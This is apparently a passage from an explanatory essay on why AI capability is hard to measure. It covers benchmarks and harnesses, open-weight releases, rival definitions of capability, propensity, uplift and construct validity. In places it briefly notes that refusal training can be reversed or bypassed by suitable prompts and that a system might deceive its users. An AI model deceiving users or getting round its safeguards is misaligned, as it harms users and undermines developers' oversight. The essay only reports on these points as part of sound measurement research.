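# Why AI capability is hard to measure, and what that does to debates about open models and risk

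## Models, tests and open weights

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is, roughly, what the system can do under stated conditions. Companies cite capability when they sell a system, governments use it to decide which systems need rules, and researchers argue from it when they debate whether a developer should publish a system for anyone to copy. These groups share no exact definition of capability and no standard way to measure it, and their estimates for the same system can differ widely. To follow the dispute, a reader needs to know something about how AI systems work, how people test them and what developers mean when they call a system open.

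### Models, weights and systems

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To build a modern model, a developer chooses a structure (the architecture) and runs a training procedure, rather than writing the rules by hand. The procedure repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the training examples better. Most parameters are weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of the network.

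According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens (short fragments of text). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active at any one step. In the next phase, post-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used their outputs to train one model that combines their skills. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and the code to run it has the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying one costs almost nothing.

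Hardly anyone uses a model on its own. People use systems, which combine one or more models with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window, standing instructions, filters and a web search tool. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. In testing, "harness" has a slightly narrower meaning: the software around the model during the test, which sets its instructions, tools, memory and number of attempts. Usage is not settled. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes the software through which an agent acts from the software that runs the test and records the outcome, both of which are needed to test an agent.

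Safeguards are the training, filters and access rules that developers use to stop a system from giving harmful help. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, whereas the software that filters questions and answers and the rules about who may open an account are part of the system around the model. A refusal reveals little about whether the model could have produced the answer. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

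### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers. Some consist of exam questions with known answers. Others consist of practical tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a second program checks whether the fix works. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model solves.

Testers make many decisions before they have any results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, described the decisions it made in evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on rented data-centre chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and the longest available reasoning before each answer. To check that the model was installed correctly, it ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's published result. For tasks that take many actions, it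 used a standard harness, in which the model reasons, uses a tool, receives the result and repeats the cycle. It also limited the model to a million tokens, by a weighted count, on two of the benchmarks and half a million on a third.

The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the US company Anthropic, depended on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, the gap was one percentage point, with DeepSeek's model scoring 90% and Anthropic's 91%. It was 16 points on PortBench, an unpublished test built by CAISI in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44% on that test and Anthropic's scored 60%.

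Several of the other figures have qualifications that would be lost if someone copied only the numbers. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on part of a set of computer-security challenges and estimated the rest of the results statistically. It averaged the results on a set of abstract puzzles by a different rule from the official one. CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, harness and budget. The harness alone can change a score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5's scores on a related programming benchmark, which were 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. A benchmark score therefore measures a model in a particular set-up, although published tables often give only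 the model's name.

### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models and publish results with each release. They know best how to get good work out of a model, but they also choose which results to include.

Two government institutes do much of the official testing. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and five large US developers had agreed to let it examine models before release. The agreements are voluntary, and the centre has no permanent basis in law. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported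 that developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was also called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Microsoft has a similar testing agreement with it.

Three groups outside government and industry come up often in arguments about capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index. METR, a non-profit organisation, estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The ARC Prize Foundation makes puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning and withholds some from the public so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI used one of these restricted sets in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

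### Degrees of openness

Outside testers can examine some models far more thoroughly than others, because developers differ in what they release. People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published in full without restrictions, but four broader levels are enough for most purposes.

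| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access through a service | Send requests, and sometimes adapt the model on the developer's terms | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Downloadable weights, restrictive licence | Run and modify the model within the licence's limits | Llama 4 |
| Downloadable weights, free licence | Run, modify and redistribute the model for nearly any purpose | gpt-oss |
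| Weights, training code and data | Also study how the developer made the model, and try to rebuild it | OLMo, Apertus 1.5 |

A model's licence affects what users may legally do with it. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which come from ordinary software, require little beyond a notice of authorship. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) contrasts them with Responsible AI Licences, which allow broad access but forbid listed harmful uses. It is unclear how much such prohibitions achieve. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Meta's Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. They conclude that possession of the weights matters more for governance than the licence terms.

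Releases cannot always be ranked from less to more open. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, is more open than gpt-oss in that it came with its data and code, but less open in that its licence restricts certain uses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a release with Apache-licensed weights and code and fully identified, available training data, but to get the weights, users must go through a download page that records their agreement to an acceptable-use policy.

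Not everyone who can download an open-weight model can run it. A model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro is far too large for an ordinary home computer, which is why CAISI used data-centre chips, though smaller open-weight models will run on a laptop. Releasing an open-weight model of any size is irreversible. Its developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies remain in use wherever people have stored them, whereas the developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model.

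### The Open Source Initiative's definition

Developers and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The term comes from software, where it refers to programs whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, published a version for AI in 2024. Under that version, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

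These freedoms mean little without the materials needed to exercise them, so the definition also lists what a developer must provide:

- the parameters, including the weights, under terms that OSI approves;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

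Most models labelled "open" fail on the second and third items, because their developers publish the weights and enough code to run them but withhold the training code and the details of the data. Others fail on the licence. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, five existing models passed when volunteers tested the draft definition: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, while BLOOM and two others would probably have passed under different legal terms. The Initiative cautions that these results are not certifications. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) examined the release terms of 45 medical models and found that none met the whole definition. Models with approved licences lacked the training code and data information, and models with published code and data had restrictive licences on the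 weights.

The definition is not always easy to apply. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) agrees that very few models qualify and that most models under Apache or MIT licences are only open-weight. But it lists T5 among the models that do not qualify, although OSI's volunteers had passed it. This may be a wording error in the paper.

The requirement for data information is the most disputed. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires developers to share the training data they legally can, say where to get data that are public or for sale, and describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as medical records. Critics want full access to all training data, arguing that nobody can reproduce or properly inspect a model without it. The OSI replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from fields like medicine.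 Both sides have a point, but for measurement the critics' concern is more pressing. If benchmark questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than skill, and an outsider who has only the weights has no direct way to check.

"Open-weight" is the accurate term for most models in debates about open release, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. Access to the weights determines whether an outsider can run, test and alter a model without the developer's consent.

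### One model at two distances from the frontier

Such access does not settle how capable a model is. The frontier is the highest level any model has reached on a stated measure at a stated date, and people often describe a model by how many months it trails the frontier. In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind based on DeepSeek's published results, and about eight months behind based on CAISI's own tests. The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's results. *DeepSeek-V4*, the company's own paper, gives a larger gap of roughly three to six months for reasoning.

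The figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake. The weights were the same, and CAISI confirmed DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, but the two sets of tests were different. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report and, as the developer, had an obvious interest in that choice. CAISI committed to its list in advance, which protects against picking favourable results. However, it is an agency of a government that regards AI as a contest with China, and outsiders cannot inspect every task it used. These are reasons to examine both figures closely, but they do not show which is right or whether a single number of months can describe the gap.

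What is a capability, if the same set of weights can appear strong on some tests and weak on others? How can anyone measure it, and know that a test measures what its makers say it does (which researchers call construct validity)? And how much should policy depend on the answer, when a law or a company's safety rules impose duties on a developer once its model reaches a stated level of capability?

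## What it means to say that a system has a capability

On the simplest definition, a capability is whatever a test shows. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated test protocol, and calls it "clearly observable". Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), three engineers at the Chinese company Baidu, start from the opposite claim in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*. They write that capability is "never observed directly" and that a score is only noisy evidence of it. Test results are observable, but someone who says that a model can write working malware is also making a claim about what it would do for other people, with other instructions, on tasks outside the test. The rival definitions propose different accounts of what that further claim means.

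### Four definitions

Some engineers treat a capability as an item on a list of requirements. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, define it as a fine-grained specification of the behaviour people expect from a model. For a program that detects pedestrians, one capability might be recognising people in wheelchairs. Ordinary software has a bug if it breaks its specification once, but a trained model will always make some mistakes, so Yang and colleagues measure how often it fails. To test whether these narrow specifications are informative, they trained 100 models to judge whether product reviews were favourable, all with similar accuracy on reviews of home and kitchen goods, and scored each on eight capabilities such as handling negation. Adding these scores significantly improved predictions of the models' accuracy on other kinds of product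 in five of ten cases. However, someone has to think of a behaviour before it can be specified, and a model may be able to do things that nobody has listed.

Li and colleagues define a capability as a model's stable pattern of performance across structured test conditions. To find the pattern, they sort questions by the information given to the model, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of the answer. Within a group of similar questions, repeated failure is much better evidence of a weakness than a single failure. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a similar definition but adds a threshold. A model has a capability when its average performance, over a range of questions and ways of asking them, stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording.

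In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind defines a system's capability as the set of targets it can reach within given limits on work and input. The limits are a work budget b and a maximum length λ for any instructions or hints. For a given task and required quality of answer, the system can reach the target if some permitted input no longer than λ leads it to an answer of that quality using no more work than b.

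In one of Sunehag's examples, a program searches for a hidden string of binary digits by testing candidates in order, and the right one comes last. For a string of 20 digits, the program needs 2²⁰ tests, or about a million. Each correct opening digit given as a hint halves the search, so ten digits reduce it to 1,024 tests. With a budget of 2,000 tests, the program can find the string only with the hint. As a much larger case, Sunehag cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that roughly 10,000 agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, using about 130 billion tokens of output. Whether "the model" can prove such a theorem depends on whether the term refers to a single run or to all the agents with their full budget.

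The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the most detailed account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They object to a view they attribute to most practitioners, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions, because a model can be right by coincidence. For example, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model answers correctly without adding the numbers.

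They therefore add a condition. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across relevant questions when the best explanation of that output is that the model is aiming at X. As shorthand, the model would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use "the model" to mean the architecture and parameters. The prompt, the method of choosing each next token and any surrounding software are background conditions, which a tester may vary to find the best result.

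Because the definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, finding one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to establish a capability. If the model fails under every set a tester has tried, another might still work. "This model cannot do X" is therefore always a more provisional claim than "this model can do X".

### What "trying" can mean for a model

Harding and Sharadin assume that today's models are not agents, so they define "trying" by what best explains a model's outputs, not as an effort of will. On their definition, a model is trying to add if the hypothesis that it is adding predicts its outputs better than the alternatives, such as that it is guessing or repeating a number from the prompt.

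They propose a behavioural test with two requirements. The output should change when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. Suppose the task is to add 23 and 34. A model that is adding correctly will answer 58 if 24 replaces 23, and will still answer 57 if the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to output 57 fails the first check, and one told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 will probably fail the second. Wrong answers can also count as attempts, provided they vary with the question in the right way.

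To evaluate a capability this way, a tester writes many questions, gives them to the model under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that do not count as attempts, and calculates the success rate among the rest for each set. The model has the capability if that rate is high enough under at least one set of conditions.

Testers who can discard outputs could dismiss any embarrassing failure as a non-attempt. As safeguards, Harding and Sharadin propose that testers decide in advance what counts as trying, and distrust a result when the model attempts only a narrow range of questions. This works well for arithmetic but less well for translation, where, as they concede, any change to the text may change the task. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much rewording is enough to rule out a memorised answer.

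A deeper objection is that two different processes could produce the same outputs under all conditions. No behavioural test could then distinguish real understanding of language from sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and suggest examining the model's internal computations when behavioural tests can't settle the question. The objection matters little for most policy questions, because malware does the same damage to a company's network whichever process produced it.

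Harding and Sharadin's account has more trouble with a model trained so thoroughly against misuse that no prompt gets it to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. As a possible repair, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some route to X be practically available to the model, and measuring availability by the probability that the model will produce the relevant text. The repair seems right, but it makes capability partly a matter of probability. That moves their account closer to Sunehag's, in which the question is how much work a given chance of success would take.

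### Five hard cases

The definitions mostly agree about a model that answers nearly every question correctly without help. The table applies them to five awkward cases. Some of the verdicts come directly from the papers that give the definitions, and others come from applying a definition to a case its paper doesn't discuss.

| Case | Harding and Sharadin: would succeed if it tried | Li and colleagues: stable pattern of success | Sunehag: reachable within limits | Yang and colleagues: meets a specification |
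|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Capable, if some conditions lead it to attempt the task and succeed | Not capable under the conditions in which it refuses | Capable, if a permitted input gets the answer within budget | Fails, unless the specification calls for refusal |
| Needs a tool or hint | Capable, if it still does the task itself | Capable only under the conditions that include the help | Depends on the input limit and on what counts as the system | Depends on whether the specification allows the help |
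| Needs a little more training | Indirect evidence of capability | Not yet capable | Not yet capable, but the cost of getting there is measurable | Not yet |
| Has memorised the answer | Not capable in general | Capable only if success extends to similar new questions | Capable of the tasks whose answers it has stored | Passes if the test examples are the memorised ones |
| Succeeds once in twenty attempts | Depends on the reliability required | Not capable | Capable, if the budget covers enough attempts | Has a 95% failure rate |

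The conditional account is most useful when applied to refusal. Developers commonly teach models to refuse by training them on human ratings of their answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that this makes a model attempt tasks less often but leaves most of its abilities intact, because the training changes the parameters relatively little, further training easily reverses it, and suitably worded prompts get around it. They also argue that if a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability but the filtered service would lack it, much as a fragile vase stays fragile inside bubble wrap. Anyone assessing an open-weight release needs to know what the model itself can do, because users can remove the filter.

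Help from outside raises the question of where the system ends. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting a component as part of the model if it stays fixed in every evaluation, and treating a model with very elaborate surrounding software as a new model. Sunehag requires only that the boundary be stated and kept the same throughout a comparison. Work done by a tool inside the boundary counts towards the system's budget, while a hint from outside counts towards the input limit. On a programming task, a hint might name the faulty function without giving the correction, but a large enough limit would allow a hint that gives the finished answer.

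A tester can also report how a model performs with and without help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, defines three success rates for a task that depends on earlier steps: when the model works unaided, when the tester supplies the correct results of those steps, and when the tester supplies false results. A model that fails unaided but succeeds when given the correct results can do the final step but has trouble with the earlier ones, which a single score would not show.

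The definitions differ on how to treat a model that needs further training before it can do a task. Harding and Sharadin say training produces a different model because it changes the parameters, but they regard success after a small amount of training as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or direct steering of the model can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Neither rule is sufficient for open-weight models. Enough training will teach a model many things it could not do before, so a "small amount" needs to be quantified. Harding and Sharadin suggest a suitable measure, the amount of computation needed to bring the ability out. Sunehag's framework has a similar measure, the least work needed to turn one state of a system into another that meets a stated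 requirement.

The accounts of capability differ most clearly over memorisation. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so its high score was poor evidence that it could reason about causes. They also discuss BERT, an older language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking how many words the sentences shared. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. On the conditional account, neither model was doing the task its testers intended.

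Sunehag is more tolerant of stored answers. Chess programs consult tables of solved endgames, and few people would deny that those programs can play endgames. He adds that a large table may help with many tasks while a short general method helps with only a few, so we can't tell which one a system is using from how many tasks it succeeds at. Harding and Sharadin can accept part of this, since they allow that a model with memorised answers has a specific ability in a setting where it will never be given a new question. The disagreement therefore matters most when someone uses results on old questions to predict results on new ones, which is the usual purpose of a benchmark.

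### Succeeding once in twenty attempts

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the number of attempts needed for a chance α of at least one success is log(1 − α) / log(1 − p), rounded up. At 5% per attempt, a 90% chance of at least one success takes 45 attempts. Sunehag gives the same calculation for models that succeed 10% and 40% of the time, which need 22 and 5 attempts.

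The 92% is useful only to someone who can recognise a correct answer. A user who can't must pick one of the 50 answers at random, and will still be right only 5% of the time. Even a user who accepts every correct answer and only 5% of the wrong ones will end up, on average, with 2.5 correct answers and about 2.4 wrong ones. The value of repeated attempts therefore depends on how easily the user can check the answers. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, whereas finding out whether a laboratory protocol works may take weeks and skills that the user lacks.

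The calculation also assumes that the 5% applies to each task separately. A 5% average over a benchmark could instead mean that the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case fifty attempts at each task would leave its score at 5%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes these cases by sorting tasks into three groups, where a model's chance of success is practically zero, in an unstable middle range, or high enough to rule out lucky guesses. Li and colleagues found an example of the first group when one of their models solved none of the questions from a 2026 mathematics competition, even with 128 attempts at each. After they trained it on examples chosen to address its specific weaknesses, it solved 26.67% of the questions within 128 attempts.

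Whether a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts "has the capability" depends on the purpose of the question. Someone choosing an accounting system will say no, but someone assessing a system that might break into computers has to consider an attacker who can try 50 times and see at once which attempts worked. Harding and Sharadin similarly argue that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, it may be concerning if a model succeeds in even one set of circumstances.

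### Performance, propensity, uplift and risk

Performance is what a system did on a particular test, and it can fall well below capability. Li and colleagues found that further training cut one model's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, by almost half. The model often produced the right answer but then kept writing, because an error in the training set-up had removed the signal from which a model learns to stop. Correcting the error raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44 with no change to the training data.

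Li and colleagues are surely right that the model's reasoning had never weakened, but this conclusion fits poorly with their own definition. They group questions by conditions that include the form of the answer, and under those conditions the model had a stable pattern of failure. To call the problem a fault in stopping, they had to ask what the model would have scored without that fault. Harding and Sharadin's account centres on conditional questions of this kind.

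The same distinction affects comparisons between models. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical prompts may be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back, and that testers should look for the conditions in which each model does best. HELM, a widely used evaluation framework from 2022, gave every model the same prompts on the grounds that prompts are part of user behavior. Both approaches are legitimate, since testing each model in its best conditions measures what it can do, and using one standard prompt measures what users will get if they don't adapt their prompts to each model.

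A propensity is what a system tends to do when it could do several things. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. In a standard statistical model, the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The chance is one half when capability equals difficulty, and more capability always raises it. With a propensity, both too much and too little can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

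P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. If u is infinite, the tendency cannot be too strong for the task, and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate the difference between a system's capabilities and its propensities, or tendencies, with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, even though both may be able to work out the averages. In experiments on six families of models, the researchers used instructions to strengthen or weaken four tendencies, including risk aversion and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge. Their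 estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted results better than either alone. The experiments provide less evidence about tendencies that arise without such instructions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits, and cites the European Union's code of practice for AI among the sources that recommend taking propensities into account.

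Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a system than without it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can create malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can create malware using the model, and note that the second may be true when the first is false. For example, a model might explain the difficult step and leave the rest to the user. Conversely, a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts may do little for a novice who can't recognise a working answer or an expert who didn't need the help. Measuring uplift therefore requires human participants, as in the biology uplift trial cited in arguments about open release. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes such studies from its definition of a capability evaluation because they treat the system's help as an intervention and measure its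 effect on people.

Risk also depends on factors outside the model, including who wants to cause harm, what else they could use, what defences exist and how bad the result would be. It depends on the model's propensities too. A system that could deceive its users but shows no tendency to do so poses less immediate danger than one that does, though the lack of such a tendency is less reassuring in an open-weight model, because users can retrain it. The same capability result can therefore support different judgements about the risk of two systems or two forms of release.

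### Whether there is one general capability

So far "capability" has meant the ability to do some particular thing. Developers and politicians also describe systems as more or less capable overall, and talk about a future system with artificial general intelligence (AGI). LawAI's literature review, *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It distinguishes definitions meant for building AI, for studying its effects on society and for regulating it, and suggests that no single definition need serve all these purposes. Sunehag, for instance, defines AGI as the ability to perform all economically valuable human cognitive work, which depends partly on what work the economy values.

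Two proposals show what a more precise definition might look like. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they perform at that level. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, reaching the 99th, and outperforming every human. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT and similar chatbots of the time as emerging AGI. The scale covers cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and is based on what a system could do, whether or not it has been deployed. They did not supply a finished set of tests.

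*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a single standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision and long-term memory. The areas come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Both models did very badly at storing new information over the long term.

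The ten-part score lets anyone see where a system falls short, but its total can mislead. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory would score 90%, yet be useless for any job in which it had to remember last week's work. Ratings on Morris and colleagues' scale depend on performance across a wide range of tasks, so two assessors who choose different tasks can put the same system at different levels.

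Dividing a machine's abilities the way psychologists divide human ones is also questionable, because the human categories summarise patterns among people that machines may not share. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) gives the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model as an example of treating statistical patterns as though they were real capabilities. It proposes estimating several abilities of a single system from how its successes and failures vary with the demands of each task, and shows that systems with similar overall performance can have very different abilities. Li and colleagues likewise note that two models with identical scores on an ordinary benchmark may fail at entirely different problems.

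Results on different tests often rise together, which is the case for treating capability as a single general quantity. Capability indices use this correlation to predict a good deal from one number. But a correlation across models does not establish that each model contains a single quantity that the number measures, and the correlation may weaken if developers begin to specialise. Sunehag's framework suggests a stricter standard, under which one system clearly surpasses another on a task if it can reach every level of performance that the other can, with no more work. Neither surpasses the other if one does better on a small budget and the other on a large one, or if each does better on different tasks.

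When two systems are each better at a different ability, their overall ranking depends on the weight given to each ability. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in memory, and another scores 70 in both. With equal weights they tie at 70. If mathematics counts for 60% of the total, the first system leads 74 to 70, and if memory counts for 60%, it trails 66 to 70. More testing cannot settle which system is more capable until someone decides how much each ability should count.

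## Whether a test measures the capability it names

Comparing a model's mathematical ability with its memory requires one test that measures mathematics and another that measures memory. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They can measure a person's height directly with a ruler, but they have to infer traits such as reasoning ability or openness to experience from answers to questions. They call such a trait a construct. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores are good evidence about the construct, an idea that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955.

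*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to AI by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A tester who treats a high score as a sign of mathematical reasoning needs evidence that the problems and the scoring rule represent that reasoning well.

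### Three accounts of validity

Theorists disagree about what that evidence should be. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts that would set quite different requirements for a benchmark called "reasoning".

Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable tasks, which they called a "nomological network." In a theory of reasoning, for example, reasoning might include continuing number sequences and solving logical syllogisms, go with good working memory, and have little to do with emotional intelligence. Testers then check whether models' scores fit the theory. Scores on two independently built sequence tests should agree, and reasoning scores should rise with memory scores but not with emotional intelligence scores. If a "reasoning"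 benchmark correlated as strongly with a geography quiz as with other reasoning tests, there would be no good reason to call whatever it measures reasoning.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence supports a particular use of the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) breaks the argument for a use into steps. Suppose a law firm wants to choose a model because it scored well on a reasoning benchmark. The firm must first assume that the model would do as well on new questions of the same kind, which requires a large, representative set of questions that had no influence on the model. It must also assume that the score would carry over to other reasoning tests, that those tests cover what people mean by reasoning, and that the firm's work needs this sort of reasoning. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the conclusion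 fails if any one of them does. A benchmark can therefore be valid for one use but not another.

Denny Borsboom's causal account of validity is the most demanding. It holds that a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning is a real attribute of the model and differences in it cause the differences in scores. To show this, researchers would have to find the mechanisms inside the model that produce reasoning. They have traced the mechanisms behind some narrow behaviours, such as addition, but not those behind anything as broad as reasoning.

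Freiesleben argues that research on language models needs the network account. The causal account depends on claims that nobody can yet support about what exists inside a model, and Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Kane accepts that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. The network account is also more practical for models than for people, because running one more benchmark on the same model is easy, whereas psychologists struggle to test the same people on dozens of constructs. Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw up the network before writing any questions, build a test for each narrow task, combine the results into a score for the capability, and only then check the correlations.

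If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory when the network predicts that the two correlate, the tests may be bad or the network may not fit machines, and the scores alone can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests, because benchmark design is still immature. But his example of a network is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which he recommends as a starting point because people understand "reasoning" in its human sense. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that applying a whole theory of human cognition to language models distorts the theory.

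Some evidence supports Kearns. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the results of 591 language models into abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, but could not get an acceptable fit. Kearns reports that they used two factors instead, one of which influenced every test and accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. This weakens the case for applying the human theory to machines, though the tests came from an existing leaderboard that wasn't designed to separate those abilities.

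Freiesleben is right that words like "reasoning" mean little until someone says what they include and exclude. Kane's approach seems more useful for a narrow question, such as whether a model can find a certain kind of security flaw, because the construct is fairly clear and most of the doubt is about the steps from the test result to its use. The two accounts are compatible to this extent, and Freiesleben expects Kane's to matter more as attention moves to the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

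### Two ways to miss the target

A test can leave out part of the ability it is named after, which Freiesleben calls construct underrepresentation. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

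A test can also measure something beyond the capability it names, which is called construct overrepresentation. GSM8K requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a fixed format, such as a structured data file, so a model can get the right answer and still fail because of the format. The scoring rule can introduce the same kind of error. In the ImageNet challenge, where programs label photographs, a program is marked correct if any of its five guesses is the right label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would get full marks. Five sensible guesses that included two other kinds of schnauzer but not "miniature schnauzer" would get none.

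Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing the skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. If one of these is background knowledge, the tester can first check whether the model has it and adjust the score. If the format is strict, the tester can allow retries.

Fixing one fault can make the other worse. A multiple-choice test avoids most formatting problems, but it doesn't test whether a model can produce an answer without options to choose from. A realistic task, such as repairing a large program, leaves out much less, but when a model fails, it is hard to tell which of the many skills involved it lacked.

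### What 445 benchmarks reported

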